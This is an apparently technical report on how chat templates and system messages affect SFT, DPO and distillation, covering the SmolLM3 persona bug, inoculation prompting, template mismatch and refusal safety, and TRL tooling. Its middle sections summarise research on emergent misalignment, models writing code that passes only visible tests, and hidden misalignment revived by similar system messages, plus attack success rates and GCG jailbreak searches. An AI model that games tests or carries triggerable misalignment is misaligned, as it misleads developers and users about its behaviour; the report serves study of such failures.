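Dropping the system messages from SFT lowers the score by 0.16 (third row), but the score is still higher than after training on generally helpful responses. This makes sense, because a good answer is worth imitating even if the reason for its style is missing. DPO would have less to learn from without the messages, since it compares one good answer with another, but Lee and colleagues did not run the same comparison with DPO.

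One model was trained with DPO on the pairs, starting from a model fine-tuned on a third of the data. DPO raised its score from 4.14 to 4.24, compared with 4.17 for SFT on all the data. The gain from DPO is small, and GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training responses and judged the results. Human evaluators rated the SFT version of Janus as better than or tied with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 in 75.2% of comparisons, which provides some reassurance about the approach in general.

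### How SmolLM3 lost its personas

Hugging Face accidentally dropped system messages while training SmolLM3. After the first SFT runs, the benchmark results looked fine, but the model consistently ignored the system message when someone asked it to play a role, such as a pirate.

The cause was a bug in the code that prepared the data. SmolLM3's template takes the system prompt through a separate argument, "custom_instructions", and the code set this argument to an empty value in every training example. In one example, the template inserted its default instead of the intended instruction, "You are a vampire technologist".

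| | Custom instructions in the system turn | Start of the assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | "You are a vampire technologist" | "Of course, even as a vampire, technology can be a bit of a challenge" |
| Actual | "You are a helpful AI assistant named SmolLM, trained by Hugging Face." | The same |

The description of the character was missing, but the reply was still in character. From such examples, a model can learn that an ordinary assistant sometimes claims to be a vampire, and it gets no practice in following a description. The trained model ignored personas in the system message and tended to switch character at random in the middle of a conversation. One part of the dataset, SystemChats, was affected most because it defined all its personas through the missing argument.

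Hugging Face reports that fixing the bug had no effect on the benchmark scores. This isn't surprising, since the benchmarks the team discusses, such as IFEval, LiveCodeBench and AIME25, test how well a model follows instructions in the user's message, writes code and solves maths problems. None of them tests whether a model stays in the role set by its system message.

The bug affected SFT data, but it could be harder to notice in preference data. Suppose that in every pair the chosen reply stays in character and the rejected one is plain. Without the character descriptions, the labels are still consistent, because the in-character reply is always preferred. The loss could therefore fall almost to zero while DPO trained the model to adopt unrequested personas.

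### A message that never changes

System messages can also be kept through every processing step without teaching the model to follow them. If every row begins with "You are a helpful assistant.", the message gives no information about which answer is better. Lee and colleagues suspected that this was why the open models they first tried adapted poorly to custom system messages. Their results partly support this explanation. Training with a default message gave almost the same score on new messages as training with none (3.87 against 3.88), and only varied messages with matching responses clearly improved the score.

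A constant message also makes it uncertain whether the trained behaviour will appear without it. If every example pairs the message "Answer in one short sentence." with a short answer, the model could learn to answer briefly in general or only after that message, since the data fit both rules equally well.

Training on varied system messages seems to make the trained behaviour less dependent on any one of them. Lee and colleagues trained Janus only on prompts with system messages, but its score dropped only slightly when they removed the messages from the test.

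Inoculation prompting, described in two studies from October 2025, deliberately ties an unwanted trait to an instruction. When the training data contain such a trait, the developer adds an instruction to show it during training, then removes the instruction when using the model. If the method works, the trait mostly disappears.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example had the system message "You always speak in Spanish.", the model answered in English at test time but still often used capitals. However, GPT-4.1 also learned the capitals less well than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, a problem Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't have.

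In another experiment, half of the training responses were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had a system message, again the one about speaking Spanish. When trained without any system message, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When trained with the message on the Spanish half, it reliably answered in French if the test prompt had no such message. Developers could create the same structure by accident if they merge preference datasets and only one source includes system messages.

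### Why the wording of the message matters

Whether a constant system message limits what a model learns depends on the message's content. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, or harmful behaviour in conversations unrelated to code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples largely prevented this, as did a more specific message about subtle errors in the code. A similar message that mentioned code but not errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless string.

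Tan and colleagues suggest that the right system message makes the unwanted responses less surprising, so SFT needs to change the model less and the trait spreads less to other contexts. To test whether earlier associations matter, they first taught a model to answer in Spanish whenever the system message was "You are Bob." Using that message during SFT then limited the spread of Spanish about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish. The equivalent message for capitals, "You are Alice.", worked less well. By the same logic, a default such as Qwen2.5's identity line may have more influence than its wording suggests if earlier training has linked it to particular behaviour, though Tan and colleagues did not test that default.

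In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found supporting evidence in four other settings. In one, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programming answers that passed the visible test but didn't solve the problem. Training with an instruction to write code that works only for that test reduced this behaviour and increased the number of correct solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as one against writing C#, worked much worse.

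Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually protected better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In the programming experiment with Qwen 2, however, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, but they still worked in training. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. In an experiment on agreeing with a user's maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

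Wichers and colleagues put their instruction in the user's message because, in preliminary tests, putting it in the system message reduced the model's abilities more. Tan and colleagues used system messages successfully, so inoculation doesn't seem to require one particular role.

### A hidden behaviour can come back

A model may still have a trait that no longer appears in ordinary tests. Tan and colleagues found that a short system message about the security of the model's code, which they hadn't used in training, could bring back broad misalignment.

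In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models gave harmful answers again when the test included the original instruction. Harmless system messages with a similar form, or messages with the opposite meaning, could also trigger the behaviour. This is consistent with the earlier finding that irrelevant messages fail to inoculate. A message may need the right meaning during training to keep a trait contained, while a much looser resemblance to that message is enough to bring the trait out later.

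A system message can trigger misaligned answers even if the training data contained no system messages. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system message, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%. With a system message to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code data, it rose to 22.3%. A developer who tests a model without the system message its users will have can therefore miss the problem.

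### Does this carry over to preference training?

All of these inoculation results come from SFT, and none of the three inoculation papers tests DPO. Evidence about reinforcement learning is less direct. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning. To approximate those conditions, they used SFT on responses the model had written itself. Conditional misalignment was generally lower than with responses from other sources, but it didn't disappear. Tan and colleagues also cite a study in which a related method reduced specification gaming (exploiting flaws in the stated goal) during reinforcement learning.

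The effect may not carry over unchanged, for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model can give only two responses to a prompt, and let $s$ be the log-odds of the unwanted one. The training data contain the unwanted response, as the target in SFT or as the chosen response in DPO. Without an instruction, the model gives this response 5% of the time, and with the instruction, 95%. The table shows how strongly the first training step pushes $s$ upwards.

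| Method | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| DPO | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |

For SFT, the push is again one minus the probability, so the instruction makes it 19 times weaker. This matches Tan and colleagues' explanation. In DPO, the margin is $\beta(s - s_{\text{ref}})$, which starts at zero in both cases because the reference model receives the same instruction. DPO therefore trains the model to make the unwanted response more likely than it was under the reference model, however likely it already is.

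Inoculation could still work with DPO for another reason, for example if the language model keeps what it learns under an unusual instruction separate from its ordinary behaviour. The two-response model can't show whether that happens, but it suggests that the choice of loss matters. SimPO doesn't subtract a reference model's log-probabilities, so with one-token responses, a $\beta$ of 1 and no target margin, its first gradient update is identical to SFT's in this example.

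## How much does the training template change behaviour, and should it match deployment?

The usual advice is to use the same template in training and deployment, because a model does best on inputs that look like its training data. Researchers mostly do this too. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens refusals, used each model's own chat template for every prompt.

An important exception to matching the training and deployment templates is fine-tuning a model that already refuses harmful requests. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that deliberately using different templates can preserve those refusals, sometimes with little loss of accuracy.

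### Equal accuracy, unequal safety

Lyu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They used supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. They trained separate copies with each of five templates, using three random seeds per template, and tested every copy under all five.

Two of the five templates are plain text, and the other three include the markers that Llama 2's chat format puts around a user's instruction. The "Alpaca" versions use the wording of an older instruction dataset. The fifth template adds a safety prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2, a system message with instructions to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe.

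To measure safety, Lyu and colleagues wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests for harmful help. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests whose answers got a 5. The table shows the results when the training and test templates matched.

| Template in both training and testing | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
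|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 15.31% | 32.98% | 11.75% | 40.08% |
| Alpaca text | 9.10% | 33.99% | 16.25% | 57.50% |
| Plain chat | 20.32% | 33.39% | 2.75% | 11.00% |
| Alpaca chat | 20.62% | 33.08% | 4.75% | 46.42% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.52% | 33.51% | 0.00% | 18.08% |

The final accuracies are within about one point of each other, but the attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 11.00% to 57.50%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the plain chat template to the Alpaca one, although the model trained with the Alpaca template answers four times as many harmful requests. Average benchmark scores also differed only slightly between templates in the Tülu 3 comparison.

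The last row is the most surprising, because the model fine-tuned with the safety prompt present throughout is less safe than one that never had a safety prompt. Most of this would not have shown up on AdvBench, an older test of 520 requests, where ASR was only 0.26% for the plain chat template and 0.32% for the one with the safety prompt.

### Training without the safety prompt and testing with it

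Lyu and colleagues got the best results by training with the plain chat template and adding the safety prompt only after training, a method they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". The attack success rate was 1.08%, and accuracy was 30.00%, 3.5 points lower than when the safety prompt was used throughout.

They repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with two other datasets, OpenOrca (general instructions) and ChatDoctor (medical conversations). All figures below are ASR on DirectHarm4 with the safety prompt present at test time.

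| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Trained without the safety prompt | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 0.00% | 1.08% | 18.08% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.75% | 4.50% | 27.00% |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenOrca | 0.75% | 2.50% | 21.50% |
| Llama 2 7B, ChatDoctor | 1.05% | 1.50% | 3.75% |

The first and third rows start from the same model and template, but one shows 0.00% and the other 0.75%. That is a difference of three requests, so gaps of this size mean little. The gaps between the last two columns are much larger, except for ChatDoctor.

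The loss of accuracy was also smaller in the other experiments. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.40% on GSM8K without the safety prompt in training and 73.09% with it. The two ChatDoctor models were equally helpful. In a single OpenOrca run, the model trained without the safety prompt scored 66.04% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, compared with 52.95% for the model trained with it.

Lyu and colleagues say that their understanding of why this works is limited. One plausible explanation is that training with the safety prompt weakens the link between the prompt and refusal. If the prompt precedes every maths problem, the model is trained on thousands of examples in which an immediate answer follows the prompt, and none in which a refusal does. Omitting the prompt from training would leave the link mostly intact.

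Other results fit this explanation. Models trained with Meta's safety prompt were also noticeably less safe when Lyu and colleagues tested them with a different safety prompt, so the damage isn't tied to the exact wording. The defence doesn't have to be a system message either. Self-Reminder, a template that adds safety instructions before and after the user's question, gave an ASR of 21.50% when used in both training and testing, but 0.17% when added only at test time to a model trained on plain chat. Inoculation prompting does the reverse, using the extra instruction only in training.

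Lyu and colleagues compared models throughout training and found that, at similar levels of accuracy, those trained without the safety prompt and tested with it still had lower ASR. This held both for Llama 2 and for GPT-3.5 Turbo on up to 40,000 maths problems. The safer models had therefore not just learned less, and stopping the usual training early would not have worked as well.

However, the method doesn't undo the damage from fine-tuning. Without the safety prompt, the model trained on plain chat still had an ASR of 11.00%, four times its original value. The operator has to add the prompt to every conversation, and anyone who can run the model themselves can leave it out. The protection is also weaker against GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply. Even with the safety prompt at test time, GCG succeeded 15.00% of the time after plain chat training, up from 2.00% before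 fine-tuning.

Adding refusals to the training data can also preserve safety. Lyu and colleagues mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, this reduced ASR on DirectHarm4 from 15.75% to 2.50% in a single run. It helped less with 100 requests that began like a maths problem and ended by asking for something harmful, where ASR fell from 38% to 12%. Leaving the safety prompt out of training gave an ASR on these requests of 5% without the added refusals and 4% with them.

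### Does any difference between templates protect a model?

The maths experiment also shows what happens with other combinations of templates. The table gives ASR on DirectHarm4 for the three chat templates.

| Template in training | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca chat | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maths training | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
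| Alpaca chat | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

Using different templates for training and testing doesn't by itself make a model safe. When the model trained on plain chat was tested with Alpaca chat instead, its attack success rate rose from 11.00% to 20.50%.

But a developer usually knows which template the model will be deployed with and only has to choose one for training. The columns are more useful for that choice, and in each one ASR is highest when the training and test templates match.

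This pattern holds reliably only for the safety prompt. When Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with the plain chat template, the model trained with that template was the safest of the three, with an ASR of 22.75% against 30.50% and 36.25% for the others. For Llama 2 trained on OpenOrca and tested with Alpaca chat, all three training templates gave ASRs between 42.50% and 45.75%. When the test template included the safety prompt, training with that prompt gave the highest ASR in all four experiments.

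A badly chosen mismatch can also erase the gains from training. After maths training with the Alpaca chat template, Llama 2 scored 15.57% on maths with the plain chat template, below the 20.32% it scored before any maths training. The usual advice to match templates is right in cases like this. What a model learns in one format carries over only partly to another, so a mismatch limits both the erosion of refusals and the gain in maths. Adding the safety prompt at test time works well because most of the maths still carries over.

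### Does the same thing happen in distillation?

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether templates matter when a small student model learns from a larger teacher. Half of the student's loss came from supervised fine-tuning on reference answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities. The data were about 11,400 harmless instructions from the public Dolly dataset. All the students were chat models that already refused many harmful requests.

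The researchers distilled each student once with its own chat template and once with a plain text format. They tested both versions with the chat template, so only the first was tested in the format it was trained on. They measured safety on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests with automated judges, and usefulness by how much the answers overlapped with reference answers.

| Student | Format in distillation | ASR, SORRY-Bench | ASR, HarmBench | Usefulness |
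|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Before distillation | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| | Plain text | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
| | Chat template | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before distillation | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
| | Plain text | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| | Chat template | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before distillation | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
| | Plain text | 34.93% | 17.81% | 23.96 |
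| | Chat template | 40.99% | 30.81% | 28.95 |

The chat template gave a higher attack success rate in all six comparisons, but some of the gaps are small. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. By that standard, the gaps of 3.5 points for Llama on SORRY-Bench and 6 points for Qwen could be due to chance, but the gap of 32 points for Gemma is far too large to be.

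The students trained on plain text may be safer only because less of their training carried over to the chat format. Plain-text training produced 16% of the improvement in usefulness that chat-template training did for Gemma, 23% for Qwen and 53% for Llama.

Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation. They point out that the Llama student distilled on plain text was less useful than one trained by supervised fine-tuning with the chat template, but had a higher ASR on HarmBench (29.81% against 22.50%). This is weak evidence because it compares two training methods. It doesn't show whether the format would still matter if two distilled students were equally useful.

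Their experiment with mixed formats comes closer to answering that. When half of the training examples used the chat template and half used plain text, Gemma's usefulness was 29.60, almost as high as with the chat template alone, and its ASR on SORRY-Bench was 38.94% rather than 51.36%. Mixing therefore removed about a third of the increase in ASR.

For Llama, mixing the two formats gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 23.06% on HarmBench, lower than with either format alone. This contradicts Budathoki and colleagues' claim that mixing never reduces ASR below the plain-text level.

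### Is the student's template the main cause?

Budathoki and colleagues also varied the teacher's template separately from the student's. They conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. The table gives the ASR for each combination.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
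| Plain text | Plain text | 19.18% | 14.25% | 27.36% | 29.81% |
| Plain text | Chat | 16.90% | 12.50% | 26.36% | 11.44% |
| Chat | Plain text | 18.33% | 12.75% | 28.33% | 13.44% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.86% | 39.75% |

Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rises sharply only when both the teacher and the student use the chat template, so these results don't support singling out the student. If the teacher uses the chat template, switching the student to it as well raises ASR by 34 points, but if the teacher uses plain text, the same switch lowers ASR by about one point. Switching the teacher to the chat template has almost the same effects. ASR rises by 33 points if the student also uses the template and falls by two points if it doesn't.

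On HarmBench, Llama had a high attack success rate (ASR) whenever the two formats matched, even if both were plain text. When they differed, ASR stayed close to its original 12.18%. Elsewhere, Budathoki and colleagues call matched chat-template distillation the primary source of the damage, which fits the results better than their claim about the student.

The mismatched students may have learned little, and the paper gives no usefulness scores for them. In the third row, the student had the chat template, and half of its loss was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning alone with that template raised Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench to 53.18%, but with a plain-text teacher added, ASR was only 18.33%. Either the teacher's probabilities counteracted most of the fine-tuning or the conflicting formats prevented the student from learning much. Usefulness scores would help to distinguish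 these explanations.

### The damage partly follows the training format

Testing only with the chat template can make plain-text training look safer than it is. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the Gemma student distilled on plain text, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.92% before distillation to 40.99% after it with plain-text prompts, but by only about three points with the chat template.

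In two of six comparisons under plain-text testing, the student distilled on plain text was less safe than the student distilled on chat. Gemma's attack success rate on HarmBench was 34.81% after plain-text distillation and 27.56% after chat distillation. Qwen's rates on SORRY-Bench were 57.65% and 54.09%, respectively.

Budathoki and colleagues also measured how far distillation turned the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, Gemma scored 0.99 after plain-text distillation and 0.53 after chat distillation.

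These measurements used the chat template, so a student trained in another format would be expected to change less. An intact refusal direction also doesn't guarantee refusals. For Llama, the similarity after plain-text distillation was 0.97, but the attack success rate on HarmBench had more than doubled.

### When the template hides what a model can do

Templates can affect usefulness even when training and testing match. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, asked official chat models to find a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text, with and without their chat templates. This changed the format only at test time.

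Most models recalled more of the keywords without the template. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 95.78% without it and 92.07% with it. For the model with the largest gap, the template reduced recall from 99.32% to 84.71%. These models could still find the sentence after chat training, but the template made them less likely to do so.

Wang and colleagues found that models paid less attention to text that the template marked as the user's. They suspect the training data caused this, because a model can often answer from what it already knows. They classified only about 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a widely used set of chat conversations, as dependent on the user's text.

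Artificially increasing attention to the user's text raised the 13B model's recall to 93.75%. This closed less than half of the gap, and the model did slightly worse on a harder reading test, so attention is probably only part of the explanation.

These results don't mean that chat models should run without templates. Wang and colleagues chose this task because it requires little of the instruction-following that templates are meant to support. Their remedy keeps the template and adds a special token to training examples that depend on the user's text. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ShareGPT, recall was 70.07% with the token and 33.78% without it. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, was lower with the token (5.74 compared with 6.49), but most of the other models they trained scored about as well or better with it.

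### How a template can exaggerate the gains from training

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how templates affect reinforcement learning when base models are rewarded for correct answers to maths questions. They tried Qwen's own maths format, the bare question with no template, and the conversation format that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which ends with an opening think tag.

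| Template for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average score before training | Score training can reach | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9% | About 40% | About 32 points |
| Qwen's maths format | 24.2% | About 40% | About 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | About 40% | About 7 points |

The final scores are similar, but the apparent benefit of training is more than four times as large with the R1 template as with none. Much of that gain is ability the model already had but the template had suppressed. The template's effect before training was even larger for the 7-billion-parameter version, which averaged 0.0% with the R1 template, 26.5% with Qwen's and 38.2% with none.

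Unlike Qwen's models, the Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often with the R1 template than without one. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's developers pretrained their models on text in which answers directly follow questions, so a question without a template already matched their training data. This hypothesis would explain why the best template differs between base models.

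A poor match also made the choice of training questions more important. With the R1 template, narrow question sets led to a lower final score. With Qwen's template, the best result came from GSM8K, whose 8,000 questions are much easier than the test questions. Liu and colleagues think training only had to reinforce reasoning that the better-matched model already had.

### What is known about DPO

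None of these experiments tested the effect of the training template under DPO. Lyu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested existing chat models, then used supervised fine-tuning for their remedy. Budathoki and colleagues used distillation and compared it with supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A limited search found no controlled DPO experiments from 2025 or 2026 that varied only the chat template.

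The closest result comes from *POPI* (2025), which proposes a method for personalising a model's answers. It varied the wording of the prompts at test time, not the training template. The average win rate of one version of the method changed by only 1.17 points, but the changes for individual models ranged from −5.25 to +6.23 points, so a small average change can hide a sizeable effect on one model.

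The safety prompt might do less harm in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT on maths teaches the model to answer immediately after the safety prompt. In DPO, both responses in a maths preference pair normally answer the question, so much of the push towards answering should cancel out in the loss unless the recipe adds an SFT term. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

Preference pairs can also teach refusals directly, with a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The developer then wants the training to carry over to deployment as fully as possible, and a template mismatch could weaken that transfer. The runs by Lyu and colleagues with added refusals are weak evidence of this. When tested with plain chat, the model trained on plain chat answered one of the 400 harmful requests in DirectHarm4, while the models trained with the other two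 templates answered eleven and six. However, these were single runs of supervised fine-tuning, and the other test templates didn't show the same pattern.

A controlled DPO test would also have to confirm that training had changed the model's behaviour at all. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusals with DPO. In one, the model ranked almost all of the training pairs correctly but still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The report attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply. If a template experiment used runs like these, every template would seem to have the same effect.

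### Which parts of the template should match?

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training with plain text and deploying with the chat template when safety is the main concern. They acknowledge that this is unusual and that nobody has verified it beyond harmless instruction data. Lyu and colleagues recommend keeping the chat template in training and leaving out only the safety prompt. Their maths experiment allows a direct comparison of the two approaches, since they tested all the models with both the chat template and the safety prompt.

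| Training template | Accuracy | ASR on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 23.76% | 0.42% |
| Alpaca text | 23.98% | 0.08% |
| Plain chat | 30.00% | 1.08% |

Removing the chat markers from training reduces ASR by at most one point but lowers accuracy by about six. Keeping the markers and leaving out only the safety prompt is therefore better for this model and task. The best choice could differ for Gemma, whose ASR on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points when both teacher and student used the chat template.

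The exception also applies only to a general safety prompt that the training data don't need, not to system messages that determine which response is preferred, as in the pairs Lee and colleagues built. A developer could omit the safety prompt from such a dataset and keep the other messages, but that combination also needs testing under DPO.

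## How do trainers detect and prevent these faults?

Developers usually monitor a DPO run by plotting the loss, the reward margin and the reward accuracy. An older version of Hugging Face's DPO page advises users to check progress on the reward graph, and describes a rising margin as a sign that the model is generating better responses. This inference is reliable only if the chosen and rejected responses differ in quality and not in format.

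### Why the dashboard misleads

A DPO run starts at a loss of 0.693 whatever the format, provided the policy and the reference model match and receive the same tokens. According to Hugging Face, TRL by default turns off dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training) in both models, so it doesn't make their outputs differ randomly. A clearly different starting value under the standard loss may therefore mean that the reference model isn't a copy of the policy, or that someone computed its log-probabilities before changing the template.

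Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, by any margin. If only the chosen responses have an end marker, it adds very little to the margin, as shown earlier. That is still enough to raise accuracy to 100% if nothing else outweighs it, even though the loss barely falls. If only the rejected responses have the marker, accuracy rises and the loss also falls a long way, so the curves look like those of a successful run.

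A held-out set doesn't solve the problem. TRL runs no evaluation during training by default. If a user turns it on, the same code normally formats the training and held-out pairs, so both contain the same formatting difference, and the model gets better at recognising it in the held-out pairs too.

All of these numbers also come from scoring finished text, so the model never has to start or end a reply itself. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that DPO and SimPO have this weakness even without a formatting fault, partly because the first tokens of a response matter more in generation than the training objective reflects. A developer therefore has to read generated text as well as check the curves.

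### What TRL checks and repairs

TRL automatically detects the data format, applies the chat template and extracts an implicit prompt. Users can also run its detection function, "is_conversational", on every row to quickly check whether a dataset mixes the two formats.

Hugging Face tells users that they usually don't need to worry about chat templates, but it also supplies modified training templates for common model families. These add invisible markers around the assistant's text so that the library can build the mask from the template. The LFM2 template, for example, puts the end-of-turn token inside the markers and the assistant header outside, because the model has to learn to produce the token but not the header. The Qwen3 template also writes the think tags in every assistant message, which makes it prefix-preserving.

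TRL switches to these templates automatically for supervised fine-tuning with the loss on assistant text only, and for GRPO with tools. Hugging Face doesn't list DPO, so someone who trains Qwen3 with DPO on conversations with tools should assume that the original template applies. They can fetch the modified one with "get_training_chat_template" and assign it to the tokenizer, but if the server keeps the original template, earlier assistant turns will have think tags in training and none in deployment.

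The modified Qwen3 template also looks for reasoning only if a message has both an opening and a closing think tag. This protects answers in which the model wrote just one of them. But if the opening tag was part of the generation prompt and the stored response has only the closing one, the template would, going by the code Hugging Face published, write an empty pair of think tags and then all the reasoning as if it were the answer.

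TRL recognises a supported model by comparing its chat template with a stored copy of the original, so it could fail to recognise the model if the publisher later edits the template. Users have to modify the templates of unsupported model families themselves.

TRL's template-cloning function gives the tokenizer and the model the same EOS token, which helps prevent a server from waiting for the wrong end marker. It also returns a list of the tokens it added to the vocabulary, so users can see whether the model needs supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

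### The boundary between prompt and response

TRL's prefix test covers only tool results because, according to Hugging Face, the library needs to identify which tokens belong to a tool result's formatting. DPO also needs the whole conversation's text to begin with the exact text of the prompt, which the test doesn't check. EasyDeL's template function does check this and raises an error if the condition isn't met, as would happen with the distilled DeepSeek models.

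Identical text can produce different tokens depending on what precedes it. An older TRL page from Hugging Face gives the example of "### Assistant:" with the Llama 2 tokenizer. The string starts with token 835 by itself, but with tokens 2277 and 29937 when it follows two newlines in a conversation. A program that searches the conversation for the standalone tokens won't find them.

Users can check for a mismatch themselves by tokenizing the prompt alone, tokenizing the prompt and response together, and confirming that the second list of token numbers starts with the first. Hugging Face doesn't mention a warning for this mismatch on its current DPO page. Cerebras handles it by moving the boundary between prompt and response back one token, which is enough if the last token of the prompt has merged with the first characters of the response.

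This check is most useful for plain text, because in most chat formats a special token or a newline separates the header from the answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, studied prompts that end partway through what would normally be a single token, which distorts the model's predictions. They report that the ends of words and tokens often don't coincide in languages written without spaces, languages with long compound words, and code. A dataset of Chinese text or programming answers can therefore have the fault even if its author always split the text between words.

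### What other libraries ask of the user

TRL expects fixed column names, while some other libraries require users to describe their data. LLaMA-Factory's *Data Preparation* explains how to do this in a configuration file. The user marks the dataset as preference data with the "ranking" setting and specifies which columns contain the instruction, any further input, the chosen response and the rejected response. A programming dataset can then keep its task under "input", and the task will still appear in the prompt. The mapping also has an entry for system messages, and a user who forgets it would presumably lose them.

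Axolotl users set the chat template, the names of the keys and roles in the data, and the parts of the conversation to mask. They can choose a template by name or use the one stored with the tokenizer. If they use the stored one, any default system message in it should also apply. Axolotl also has a loader for preference data in Argilla's layout, which converts the role names and builds the prompt and both responses. The developers test its output with a Llama 3 template and with the tokenizer's own. Axolotl's list of common problems covers an EOS token that is missing from the template or wrongly masked, an empty turn, and a tokenizer with no template.

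The libraries differ more in how they treat system messages. In ms-swift's *Custom Dataset*, a system message in the dataset takes priority over one from the command line, which takes priority over the template's default. This preserves the messages in data where every row has its own, but if only some rows have one, the others silently receive the command-line message or the default. The loader in PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.preference dataset* can add one new system message to every sample, for both the chosen and the rejected response. This keeps the added message the same on both sides, but training with a single message doesn't teach the model to follow others.

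AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has the strictest rule, which requires any system message in a row to come first and be the same in the chosen and rejected conversations. DPO's derivation assumes this, but a row can pass the check even if the shared message isn't the one the annotator saw.

### Checks before training

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. Some are established practice, and others follow only from how the loss and the templates work.

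Trainers can first decode several finished examples and read them with special tokens visible and the prompt and response printed separately. A reply in the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* recommends checking which tokens receive loss, because a run can finish even when the wrong ones do. It also suggests storing the prompt and answer separately, so that trainers don't have to reconstruct the boundary between them from a template.

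Reading a sample of preference pairs is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If 5% of pairs have a fault, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If only 1% have it, the chance with 20 pairs falls to 18%. It therefore makes sense to sample each source dataset separately and to add the longest examples, the shortest ones and those with tools or several turns.

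A program can then count BOS and end markers in every example. A Llama 3 pair should have one BOS token at the start of the prompt, none in either response, and one end-of-turn token at the end of each response. According to EasyDeL, its DPO code always appends an EOS token when it tokenizes a response, so the response ends with two markers if the template has already closed the turn. An answer cut off by the length limit during sampling also gets an EOS token, which makes it look complete.

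Trainers should count EOS tokens before padding, which extends shorter sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL pads with EOS, and a count over the padded batch would include hundreds of these padding tokens. In that case, trainers should also check the mask, because code that masks padding by its token ID would mask the real EOS token too.

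Trainers next compare the training tokens with those the serving software sends to the model. *Tokenization Gotchas* recommends decoding the server's input immediately before the model processes it. In its example, the training data contain tokens 6504, 13 and 32001, but the server omits token 13, a newline. Comparing token numbers is safer than comparing decoded text because, as Hugging Face points out, different token sequences can decode to the same string. For the same conversation, the training and serving tokens should be identical up to the first token of the answer.

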